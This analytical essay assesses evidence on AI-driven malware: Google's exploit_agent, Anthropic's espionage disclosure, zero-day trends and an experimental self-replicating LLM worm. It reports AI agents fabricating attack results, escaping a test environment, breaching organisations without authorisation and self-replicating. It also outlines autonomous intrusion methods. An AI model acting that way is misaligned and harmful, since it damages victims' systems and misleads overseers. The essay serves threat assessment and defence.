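Attackers may also need less skill than they used to. In his essay on the Five Eyes warning, Schneier argues that computers have separated the ability to do harm from the skill it once required, and that AI is quickly widening the gap. Doctors rarely poison people, partly because their years of training also teach them a code of ethics, but someone who relies on a machine for the skill has had no such training.

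Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* raises the possibility that attackers could search for new vulnerabilities during an attack, instead of months beforehand. This change would weaken the continuity argument more than any other. Hultquist's point about known, unfixed flaws would no longer hold, because an organisation could have installed every available patch and still be open to attack.

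In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), only days after stressing how familiar the weaknesses were. The two positions are compatible, because attackers can have much better tools and still pick easy targets. The agency also expects AI-driven malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). Even in those attacks, Horne expects the attackers to use AI on known flaws in old technology (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

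Familiar methods can still cause serious damage, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed in 2017. The NCSC finds that good practice would stop nearly all attacks, but that depends on organisations following it, and many that could have done so in 2017 did not.

### The questions that divide the two views

Both sides expect more attacks and think many organisations are badly prepared. Another attack on the scale of NotPetya would not settle the argument, because it would be consistent with both views. The two sides make different predictions on five questions of fact.

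| Question | If AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks | If catastrophe is a realistic danger |
|---|---|---|
| How much of an attack can run without people? | Skilled people still choose the targets and step in when the software gets stuck | Software can go from the first break-in to serious damage alone |
| Can malware learn enough about a target to find new ways in? | It mostly finds weaknesses that the owner could already have fixed | It keeps finding new ones after the owner has fixed the old |
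| Can it survive once defenders know about it? | It needs scarce chips or a hosted model, and defenders can cut it off from them | Copies on stolen machines replace the ones that defenders remove |
| Can it disable power, water or government systems? | It disrupts offices and some services, and operators recover | It damages or shuts down many essential systems for a long time |
| Do ordinary defences still work? | Yes, for organisations that apply them properly | They fail even in well-run organisations |

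## How much of a real attack now runs without people

Attackers have handed a growing share of their work to AI since 2025, but no published case shows AI carrying out an attack by itself from the first break-in to serious damage. In November 2025 the most advanced malware on record could query a language model while it ran, and the company that found it treated it as an early experiment. A year later Google found a system that broke into organisations without anyone directing each step, though people had built it, supplied it with AI models and decided what it was for.

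Most of the evidence comes from Google and Anthropic, which can both see how people misuse their own models. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Outsiders can rarely check what the two companies report, and both have something to sell. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced Google's November 2026 findings and also promoted its defensive product. A company that invented attacks would probably get caught, because its rivals investigate many of the same break-ins. Companies with something to sell are more likely to exaggerate in their headlines, which tend to be bolder than the findings.

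### Malware that consults a model

On 5 November 2025 Google reported the first malware it had seen using a language model while running. Two examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, asked a model to write some of their instructions. Google linked PROMPTSTEAL to hackers working for Russian military intelligence, who used it against targets in Ukraine. PROMPTFLUX seemed to still be in testing and could not yet break into anything.

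Both fit the definition of AI-driven malware, but the AI decided very little. People chose the targets, delivered the malware and decided in advance which prompts it would send to the model. Any competent programmer could have written beforehand the commands that PROMPTSTEAL requested for collecting documents and details of the infected machine. Google called the technique "still nascent". In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, described the attackers as "experimenting". Given her role, she had no obvious reason to play the discovery down.

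### The espionage campaign of 2025

The following week, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its commercial programming agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, AI carried out 80–90% of the operations, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They picked the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations, and Anthropic did not name the victims.

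The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain exactly what it counted. An agent can make thousands of small requests in the time a person takes to make one decision, so if Anthropic counted actions, the agent would account for nearly all of them even if the person's decision mattered most. A share of working hours would be more informative, because skilled labour limits how many attacks a group can attempt.

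Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work and a team of five has 200 hours a week in total. The team can manage two attacks a week. If AI does 80% of the work, each attack needs only 20 hours from people, and the team can manage ten. At 90%, it can manage twenty. If AI does a share *a* of the hours, the same people can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many attacks. The last few human decisions therefore matter a great deal, because without them labour would no longer limit the number of attacks. If Anthropic's percentage reflects hours of work, the attackers it described are somewhere on this curve.

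Several security specialists doubted the account. Companies that investigate an attack usually publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that others can look for the same intruders in their own networks. Anthropic published none. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that its report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Critics also suspected advertising, since a company benefits when people think the model it sells is powerful. That suspicion seems only partly fair, because few companies would choose to announce that foreign spies had used their product.

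According to Anthropic's own account, the agent often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so a person had to check its work. An attacker who relies on such an agent therefore saves less labour than the percentage suggests, and one who removes the human checker has to accept more failures.

Google has since described other attackers using agents in similar ways, which makes the broad outline easier to believe. In a later study, Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. This supports the view that AI speeds up familiar attacks. But ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent deciding what to do next, so the comparison could hardly have detected a change in who makes the decisions.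 Anthropic regards the use of such agents as the mark of the most dangerous groups.

### From chatbots to agents

Google, which publishes findings on attackers' use of AI every quarter, had evidence in February 2026 that state-sponsored groups were using its Gemini model at nearly every stage of an attack, although CyberScoop found nothing fundamentally new in the findings. The groups mostly asked for help with research and with winning the trust of people they meant to deceive. According to Google, attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents. Google's John Hultquist told CyberScoop that many countries were still working out where AI helped more than it got in the way.

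Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards its sellers had bypassed. Its customers therefore also depended on companies that could cut off their access.

In May 2026, Google reported that an attacker had code to exploit a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the software's maker. Google believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had identified. It wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but that finding it first might have prevented this. AI helped to prepare the attack, but people planned it and chose the targets. Nobody knows how many organisations the exploit would have reached. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving towards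 "industrial-scale" use of AI, but that phrase covers any use of AI, so it is little guide to how much of the work attackers had left to AI.

The clearest example before the autumn of an attack delegated to AI took place between April and June, and Google reported it in September. A criminal who had broken into one organisation's cloud computing account used AI agents there to steal logins from many others. The agents planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, and took thousands of logins. They handled errors themselves and did not need constant supervision, according to CyberInsider, a security news site. The criminal supplied a short request and some instructions prepared in advance. ITPro noted that attacks of this size and speed usually come from larger groups with more resources.

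Google's researchers considered the attack's methods ordinary but its speed and independence remarkable. They did not name the victims, and how the criminal used the stolen logins remains unknown. A criminal who steals a login must still take further steps to do harm with it. On another server, Google found a system for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Criminals have long had more stolen passwords than they could use, so software that identifies the valuable ones may help them more than software that steals more.

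State-backed groups were not obviously ahead. The September findings included a group linked to China that tried, without success, to build an agent that could observe a target, reason about what to do and explore the network. By November Google was again reporting a group linked to China working on an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Publicly known cases may be a poor guide to what governments can do, though, because Google is least likely to find the tools of the most capable spies. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that well-funded states still had an edge in long, carefully targeted operations, while AI was lowering the cost of specialist work for smaller criminal groups.

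In late August, attackers hit many more victims by exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write their own working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a second wave of attacks hit hundreds of organisations, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believed that the attackers had used language models to build their exploits. In one organisation, the attackers went from initial access to full control of the network within minutes.

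Besides writing code, the AI in the PaperCut campaign tested known flaws and compiled lists of targets. It is unclear how often people stepped in. The attackers' speed in one network, where they needed only a few minutes, doesn't prove much by itself about automation. Hutchins's figures on break-out times include a case of 27 seconds, and anyone can compromise a badly configured network that quickly.

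### exploit_agent

Google made its strongest claim in the 16 November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Its researchers had found an AI system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server left exposed to the internet. The system turned newly published patches into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them, and launched those attacks without waiting for anyone's approval. The server also held data taken from victims. Most of the evidence about targets pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors.

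Google did not name a group or a government. Its researchers found comments in Russian on the server, which suggest that a Russian speaker built or ran the system. This is fairly weak evidence, since attackers can plant comments in any language and the person who writes a tool may not be the one who uses it. One comment showed where to enter the access keys for the system's AI models, so a person had to start it, even if nobody had to guide it afterwards.

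As Matthews noted, Google has not disclosed how many organisations the system broke into. The stolen data shows that there was at least one. The number matters because thousands of break-ins would be a serious problem even if the system never got into a well-defended network, while a handful of break-ins at neglected websites after weeks of trying would be little cause for concern.

There is also some doubt about how far into an attack the automation went. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that AI had run every stage of the intrusion with no person involved. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, gave Information Age a narrower account, in which AI found the flaws, wrote the exploits and used them to get into organisations. The server also held programs for the later stages of a break-in, including one that removed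 rival attackers' malware. Their presence does not show that AI decided when to run them, and a person may well have chosen what to steal.

The early stages are also the easiest to automate. A program can immediately detect whether it has got into a website, but it can't as easily identify which files inside are worth money, or which of a water company's computers controls the pumps. Dubber and Lazar thought such decisions inside a network were the part AI had yet to master, and the published evidence on exploit_agent does not show that it has.

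Many AI-written exploits do not work. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, issued patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and according to Otto most of them were useless and probably written by AI. Google has not linked these exploits to exploit_agent.

A high failure rate handicaps an automated attacker less than it would a person. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, since a model that analyzes a flaw incorrectly tends to repeat the mistake. Each failure may also leave a trace that defenders can find.

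Attackers don't always pay for the AI they use. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and running AI on the cloud accounts of companies they had broken into. Some of those companies faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total for the worst-hit reached $1 million. Hutchins's estimate that a successful AI attack would cost thousands of dollars may well be right, but that cost deters attackers less when someone else pays it.

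Still, exploit_agent differs from the malware that Dubber and Lazar fear, because it ran on its operator's server and attacked other computers from there. The published findings don't describe it copying itself to the machines it broke into or continuing the attack from them, so removing the server would presumably have stopped it. PROMPTSTEAL ran on its victims' machines but made hardly any decisions. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues ran on the machines it infected and made its own decisions, on an isolated network. No publicly reported criminal or state attack has done both yet.

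Other attackers have used AI for parts of an intrusion. One, who had targeted an American aerospace organisation, used a publicly available set of AI agents intended for security testing. Another adapted a similar tool and used it from late August to early October to search a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Riley reports that such tools automate separate steps of live intrusions. This use of AI is probably more typical of attacks in late 2026 than exploit_agent, since most attackers do not need to remove every person from the work.

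### Google's Stage 5

Google grades attackers' use of AI on a scale of autonomy, and in November its analysts concluded that the threat had reached Stage 5. At Stage 5, AI models carry out several steps of an attack, with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google*, The Hill). The steps of an attack are finding a weakness, breaking in, exploring the network, and stealing data or doing damage.

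This definition seems to conflict with the rest of Google's announcement, which described attackers building exploits "all without human involvement". The two are compatible if the operator sets up the system and then leaves it alone. But the definition would also cover an operator who steps in whenever the software gets stuck, which is a much lower degree of autonomy. A Stage 5 rating therefore doesn't show whether skilled people still have to intervene, which is the first of the questions that divide the two views of AI-driven malware.

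The campaign that Anthropic disclosed a year earlier also seems to qualify, since AI handled several stages of the attack and people made four to six decisions. If it does, the threat had reached Stage 5 by the autumn of 2025, and Google's announcement marked the spread of the practice, or Google's own confirmation of it, more than the start of a new stage.

The scale also does not measure how well an attack works, so a stage is best read as a description of how attackers divide the work between people and software. A system that reaches Stage 5 may fail nine times out of ten, attack only neglected websites, or steal nothing of value. WannaCry, a conventional worm, would score nothing on a scale of this kind because it used no AI, yet it closed parts of the NHS.

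### Whether it was the first

Many news reports called exploit_agent the first fully automated cyberattack, or the first by AI. The broader claim is wrong if taken literally, because the Morris worm of 1988 spread without anyone directing it. Exploit_agent was different because it wrote new exploits as new patches came out.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted, in one sense, with less human direction than exploit_agent, whose operator wanted it to break into websites. The OpenAI agent also used zero-days, which are harder to find than flaws that a software maker has already fixed. In September, The Record reported that Google had admitted that Gemini also breached three companies during a security test.

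Vanderlee's wording avoids most of these problems. She called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified" of an attacker automating the work from discovery to break-in. The word "identified" allows for earlier cases that Google missed, and an OpenAI agent under test was not an attacker in the ordinary sense. The first deliberate use probably matters more for judging the threat than the first accident, because criminals can repeat and improve a method and have no reason to call in their victims' security teams.

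There is still no published case of criminals or a state running a system that finds new flaws and exploits them with nobody involved, although the July episode suggests that the models are capable of it. Riley writes that in September Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, and that this had changed by November. But the September statement, as CyberInsider reported it, was about systems that find and exploit zero-days by themselves. Exploit_agent attacked flaws that already had patches, so it was not an example of such a system.

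Google thinks attackers may have deliberately chosen to use AI on patched flaws because this may be more efficient than hunting for unknown ones. This is good news for an organisation that installs patches within a day or two, but if patching takes a month, it makes little practical difference whether an attacker's AI finds new flaws or studies old ones.

### The rise in zero-days

Google's figures on zero-days appear more alarming. It counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of about eight per month in 2025. The longer record comes from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year.

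| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| 2026, before August | – | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

The rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but one busy month is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the increase from eight to 11 over a longer period. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, the count would normally vary by about three in either direction (the square root of 11), and a month with 22 would be extremely rare. They don't turn up independently, because a single group often uses several together, as the attackers did with the two PaperCut flaws in August, and investigators who find one often find others nearby.

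Neither figure shows that AI was the cause. The count covers zero-days that attackers exploited and someone detected, but it does not record how the attackers found them. A flaw looks the same whether a person or a model discovered it. Better detection would also raise the count, and defenders have been using AI to look harder. The highest total before 2026 was in 2023, when language models were far less capable, so the count can evidently rise for other reasons.

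AI could also be responsible indirectly. Software makers and researchers now use it to find flaws, and the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, although a handful of companies accounted for many of them. An attacker who has kept a zero-day secret for years has good reason to use it before somebody else finds it and the software's maker issues a patch. This would produce a burst of attacks even if the attackers had never used AI. It is only a possibility, and the monthly totals are also consistent with the simpler explanation that attackers are using AI to find more flaws.

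Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. But Google's researchers attributed the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

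The later August figure casts some doubt on that conclusion. If the average of 11 held from January to July, there were about 99 exploited zero-days by the end of August, already more than in all of 2025. That would be about 70% of the 141 exploited flaws, almost the same proportion as in 2025 (90 of 127). The comparison is rough because Google may have compiled the two sets of figures differently, but it suggests that attacks on zero-days grew about as fast as attacks on flaws that were already public.

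A case from February shows how hard it is to tell what AI contributed to an attack. An AI agent built by researchers at Hacktron AI, working by itself, found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, whose products control access to other organisations' computers. The researchers were trying to make the software safer. Within four days of the flaw becoming public, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week there were six. Their speed alone does not prove that any of them used AI to exploit the flaw.

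## Whether AI-driven malware can learn from its targets

AI-driven malware can learn from its targets in most of the ways that matter to a defender, though researchers have shown this only on undefended machines. The main evidence is an experimental worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026. Although its AI model did not change, the worm found ways to break into machines it had no prior information about, shared its findings with other copies of itself, and used information published after the model's training had ended.

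People use "learn" for at least four things that malware might do. It might adjust to one machine during an attack, by detecting that an attempt has failed and trying something else. It might store what it found on one machine and use it on another, or pass it to other copies. It might look up newly published flaws that were not in its model's training data. Or it might retrain, changing the model itself to get better at breaking in.

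AI researchers often use "learning" to mean only retraining. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a language model responds. Using the model afterwards does not change them, so a model that has just failed to break into a hundred machines is no better at it than before. Malware can adjust, remember and look things up without changing the weights. It keeps notes outside the model and feeds them back in before the next decision, so it loses what it has learned if it loses the notes.

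Conventional malware can learn a little from its targets, as NotPetya did when it used stolen logins to spread, but its developers have to decide beforehand what information it will collect and how it will use that information.

News reports on the worm seldom separated these meanings. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) quotes David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, who said that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one "can learn". He is right if he meant adjusting, remembering or reading up, but the worm did not retrain. Lie is not entirely independent of the research, since four of the worm paper's six authors work at his university and the paper acknowledges his comments.

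### The experiment of June 2026

Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to resemble a company's network. It included servers, office workstations and small internet-connected devices. They gave every machine at least one weakness common in real companies. The weaknesses were either documented software flaws or setup mistakes, such as leaving the default password in place. A patch would fix only the software flaws.

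They then ran 15 trials, each time releasing the worm from a single machine and leaving it alone for seven days. The worm started each trial with no information about which machines were on the network or what weaknesses they had. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one graphics chip, so it was much less capable than the best models available.

The worm could change its own code, so its records of what it had done were unreliable. The researchers therefore also inspected the machines directly and counted only the successes that both sources confirmed. This makes the main results a fairly solid description of what happened on that network.

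| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Machines taken over | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
| Machines running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

One of the paper's headline figures, that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, is wrong. The correct share is 70% (23.1 out of 33). The 73.8% comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, which gives the worm's success rate once it had found a weakness. The 62% for machines that ended up running a copy is correct.

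The worm's copies also made further copies, reaching the fifth generation in a typical run and the seventh in two of the 15 runs. Nobody guided the worm after its launch, but Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the work, stressed in an interview with eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), that a person had to launch it.

### Good diagnosis, poor execution

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the success rate of a complete attack at roughly 37% by multiplying the rates for finding a weakness (about 80%), exploiting it (about 53%) and copying the worm across (88%). The two figures are compatible because an attempt can count towards the 44% without leaving a working copy behind. Clark thought the rate was high enough to be worrying, but low enough to make the worm a useful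 test for future open-weight models.

On the whole, the worm was better at choosing an attack than at carrying it out. In about two-thirds of its failures, it had correctly identified the weakness and chosen a suitable way to exploit it, but the code it wrote did not work. In another quarter, it identified the type of weakness but could not find its exact location on the machine. It also sometimes inferred flaws that did not exist.

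Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes, and a self-replication study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, provides some evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% in a year as new models came out. Palisade's agents faced different targets, so the worm might not improve as much, but a low success rate with a small model from 2025 is not much reassurance about later models.

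The best evidence that the worm could adapt is that it handled mistakes in setup about as well as documented flaws. It identified the documented flaws in 80% of cases and the setup mistakes in 83%, then exploited 52% of the documented flaws and 55% of the setup mistakes. (These rates are higher than 44% because they weight every machine equally, so a few machines with many failed attempts count for less.) A conventional worm with a large enough collection of ready-made attacks might have handled the documented flaws. But a setup mistake can look different on every machine, so the worm had to work out how to exploit it from what it found there.

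The malware's ability to adjust varied with the type of attack. It succeeded 72% of the time when it already had a foothold on a Linux machine and needed fuller control. It succeeded between 34% and 49% of the time against web applications, in attacks that relied on passwords, and when seeking fuller control of Windows machines.

Palisade's study also supports the claim that agents can adjust. The agent attacked three machines, each with a different vulnerability, and got into all three without being told what the vulnerabilities were. Three is a small sample, but a separate team using different software reached a similar result.

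### Memory or persistence

It is harder to tell how much the worm's memory helped it. The copies shared what they found, so a password found by one could help another break into a different machine. The attacks that relied on passwords are the clearest evidence that this worked, because the worm typically had to bring the password from another machine.

But the worm also succeeded through repetition. When one copy failed to get into a difficult machine, others tried, each reasoning from scratch. Repeated attempts can succeed without any learning, since three independent attempts with a 44% chance each would give an 82% chance of at least one success. The overall results do not separate the effect of memory from the effect of repeated attempts. Running the same worm with sharing switched off could separate them.

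If the worm took over each machine only once, 23 takeovers at a 44% success rate imply about 52 attempts in a week, of which about 29 failed. On a monitored network, each failure would have given defenders a chance to detect it. A worm that learned from each failure would need fewer attempts over time than one that mainly repeats itself, so defenders would have fewer chances to detect it.

### Flaws newer than the model

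Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, so the worm had to rely on published information supplied to it. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

This is good evidence that the worm could learn by reading, but its success rate varied widely between the machines. It succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on one, 13 of 23 on another and 13 of 27 on the third. The flaws on the first two only help an attacker who is already on the machine gain more control of it. The flaw on the third let an outsider in, and there the worm failed slightly more often than it succeeded. The 67 attempts also involved only three flaws, so the sample is smaller than it sounds.

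For the two flaws that needed an existing foothold, a single document was enough, and it contained exploit instructions that were already public. The worm therefore showed it could follow instructions its model had never seen, which is easier than working out an attack from a bare description of the flaw. The test network had no internet connection, and the researchers had put the documents within the worm's reach, so it did not have to search for the information.

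Guan and colleagues write that the worm can take in new vulnerabilities within hours of their disclosure. It seems plausible that the software can do this, but the experiment did not measure it. Either someone would have to keep sending the worm new information, or the worm would have to find it while spreading through networks whose owners might cut off its internet access. If the attacker sends the information, they need a way to reach the worm's copies, which is the same weakness that ordinary malware has when it relies on a command server.

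Reading up is also the form of learning best supported by evidence from real attacks. The exploit_agent system worked from newly published patches, though it ran on its operator's server. The AI agents that stole logins from many organisations earlier in the year dealt with errors by themselves, which is a form of adjusting. No published account of a real attack describes copies of AI-driven malware running on victims' machines and pooling what they have learned.

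### Retraining

Nobody has publicly shown malware that improves its own model as it spreads. Guan and colleagues used their model as downloaded, without altering it. The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own program, which bears on whether malware can repair itself, but those changes did not affect the model's weights.

Retraining a small model does not always take much computing. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wei and colleagues improved the performance of a model with 32 billion weights by more than 40% in eight hours on one high-end chip, partly by training it further. But Wei and colleagues worked in a controlled setting and could reliably tell success from failure. A worm would have to retrain its model on hijacked machines, and a bad round of training could leave it worse at breaking in.

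Attackers may also have little need for malware that learns from its targets. Developers keep releasing better open-weight models, and building the next worm around one of those is probably easier than building a worm that learns. If so, AI-driven malware will improve the way conventional malware does, when somebody releases a new version.

### What the test network left out

The experiment gives little idea of how the worm would perform on a defended network. Every machine had a weakness that the worm could exploit, and no machine ran antivirus or other security software. The network was not segmented, so the worm could reach any machine from any other. Nobody responded to the attack. The worm also began inside the network, so the researchers did not test whether it could get in from outside.

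Guan and colleagues chose these conditions deliberately. They wanted to know whether a worm could reason about varied weaknesses, and they would have learned little about that from hardened machines. The 62% therefore does not predict how much of a real company's network such a worm would infect.

A rough calculation shows why. A worm keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy. If a copy can reach *m* machines, can exploit a share *v* of them, and succeeds in copying itself to a fraction *s* of those, it produces about *m* × *v* × *s* new copies. The first copy on the test network could reach 33 machines, all of them exploitable, and the worm eventually spread to 62% of them, which gives about 20 new copies.

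In an office where each machine can reach 20 others and the worm could exploit one in 20 of them, the same success rate gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.62, or about 0.6, and the outbreak would probably die out. If it could exploit one in five, the answer would be about 2.5, and the worm would spread. (The calculation is generous to the worm, because the 62% reflects repeated attempts by many copies over a week, with nobody trying to stop them.)

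Much therefore depends on *v*, which the researchers set to one. For a conventional worm, *v* is the share of machines with one of the few flaws it was built to exploit, and patching can bring it close to zero. For an adaptive worm, *v* is the share with any weakness it can use. Papernot told AFP, in an interview published by eNCA, that such weaknesses include reused passwords and badly configured databases, so defenders have to think of every weakness a device might have. He is surely right that *v* is higher for an adaptive worm, but how much higher it would be in a well-run organisation is unknown, and this experiment was not designed to measure that.

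The researchers also didn't test how the worm responds when a defender fixes a weakness during an attack. Those who fear a catastrophe expect malware to keep finding new ways in after the owner has closed the old ones. On the test network, the worm needed only one way into each machine, and nobody closed any. It also found no zero-days. Guan and colleagues stress that it didn't need to, since most real attacks exploit known flaws and setup mistakes. But a careful owner could have fixed every weakness it used before the attack, as people who see AI as speeding up familiar attacks would expect.

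The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. SQL Slammer, by comparison, reached most of its victims within minutes. A worm normally spreads faster as it multiplies, but the number of infected machines on the test network rose in roughly a straight line at first. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show the usual acceleration.

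Even five days may be too fast. In the main runs, the worm did not have to run its model on the machines it had taken over, because all the copies shared a pool of the project's 30 graphics chips. (In a separate test, the worm set up its own copy of the model in 22 of 32 attempts.) Guan and colleagues accept that sharing the chips could make the spread look quicker than it would be in practice, but they write that it does not inflate the overall success rate. That would be true if the worm had unlimited time, but each run lasted seven days, and a slower worm would have reached fewer machines by the end.

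Other choices made the worm weaker than a real attacker's might be. It used a small model and didn't try to hide or steal access to more powerful hosted models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of ways attackers could compromise AI agents, calls the experiment stronger evidence for "autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". The review bases this partly on the worm's lack of stealth and partly on the vulnerable network. An attacker could add stealth, but we don't know whether a small model could stay hidden while breaking into other machines, particularly if more than half of its attempts failed.

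The University of Toronto's publicity went well beyond the results. *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026) warned of a risk to "everything from laptops to the power grid". The test network contained no operational technology, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about power grids.

### What the researchers withheld

Guan and colleagues thought it would be unethical to keep the result secret, because criminals and states were probably working on something similar and defenders needed time to prepare. But a full account would help people build such a worm, so they published the results without naming the model. They also left out important parts of the software that directs it and some details of the experiments.

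They have not released the worm's code either. The University of Toronto is setting up a process to vet researchers who want to use it for defensive work. They plan to make the test network public, since it is less sensitive, so that others can test their own defences on it. Before publishing, they took advice from the university and informed several Canadian government bodies.

While building the worm, the researchers gave it no means of covering its tracks, because this would have made it more dangerous without making the result more convincing. They also kept it on virtual machines with no internet access and placed the controls outside those machines, where the worm could not tamper with them. The worm never escaped. OpenAI's models did escape from a test environment that summer, so the researchers' recommendation that independent experts review containment plans for such experiments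 looks sensible.

The secrecy makes the result hard for outsiders to check. They cannot tell how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the software around it. Guan and colleagues think the software made the difference, and that earlier studies underestimated small models because they tested them with simpler software. Other researchers would need access to the worm to test this claim properly. Nobody appears to have published a replication since June, or a test of the worm on a defended network.

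### Later evidence and criticism

The closest thing to a follow-up came from Anthropic in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether AI models could install themselves on cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and television boxes. One small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. This is further evidence that models can adjust to unfamiliar machines, although getting a model to run on a device is a different task from breaking into it.

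Zhou and Freeman found small models less capable than Guan and colleagues did. In their tests, models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Only larger models managed the whole sequence, and that was in simplified tests. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Guan and colleagues built software to help their model with the difficult parts, including the copying, and Zhou and Freeman may have given theirs less help. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

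Published criticism has mostly concerned the test conditions. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thought Palisade's study was valuable but compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He said the outcome might look "far less scary" in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. He was speaking in May, before Guan and colleagues published their paper, but his objection applies at least as well to a network with no monitoring. His prediction about the effect of monitoring remains untested, as does the opposite view.

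Papernot complains that academics know too little about what attackers are already doing. He told AFP that academics learn only what AI developers are willing to release, and he wants governments to make reporting security incidents mandatory. Without such reports, researchers have to build a threat in the laboratory before they can start working on countermeasures, and they may not find out what real attackers' malware can learn until an attack has begun.

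## Whether it can repair itself and survive attempts to shut it down

AI-driven malware can recover from some of its own mistakes, but no public case shows hostile malware fixing a weakness in its own code while defenders were exploiting it. The evidence that malware could survive attempts to shut it down is stronger, though much of it is older than language models. Malware is hard to stop when it has many copies and doesn't depend on anything defenders can switch off, such as a hosted model.

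### Errors, flaws and lost copies

AI agents routinely recover from errors, as the agents that stole thousands of logins in spring 2026 did. Recovering from errors keeps an attack going, but it does not help malware once defenders have found its weaknesses.

Malware has bugs, and defenders sometimes exploit them. In early 2020 James Quinn, a researcher at the security firm Binary Defense, found a flaw in the installer of Emotet, the malware that spread through its victims' inboxes. He wrote a small program that made the installer crash, and defenders quietly shared it for about six months, until Emotet's developers happened to change the code. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, contained a copy of a published routine for verifying files that had a flaw. Conficker's developers fixed the flaw in a later version, after the routine's designers had fixed the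 original. In both cases people fixed the flaw. Malware that could find and fix such flaws by itself might make a trick like Quinn's useless within hours.

In August 2016, DARPA, the American military's research agency, publicly demonstrated that computers could patch software at the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Without human help, seven computers looked for flaws in programs they had never seen before, patched their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. The score for each program multiplied marks for keeping it available, keeping attackers out and breaking into rivals' copies. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and an inefficient patch slowed it down afterwards, so leaving a flaw alone was sometimes the better choice.

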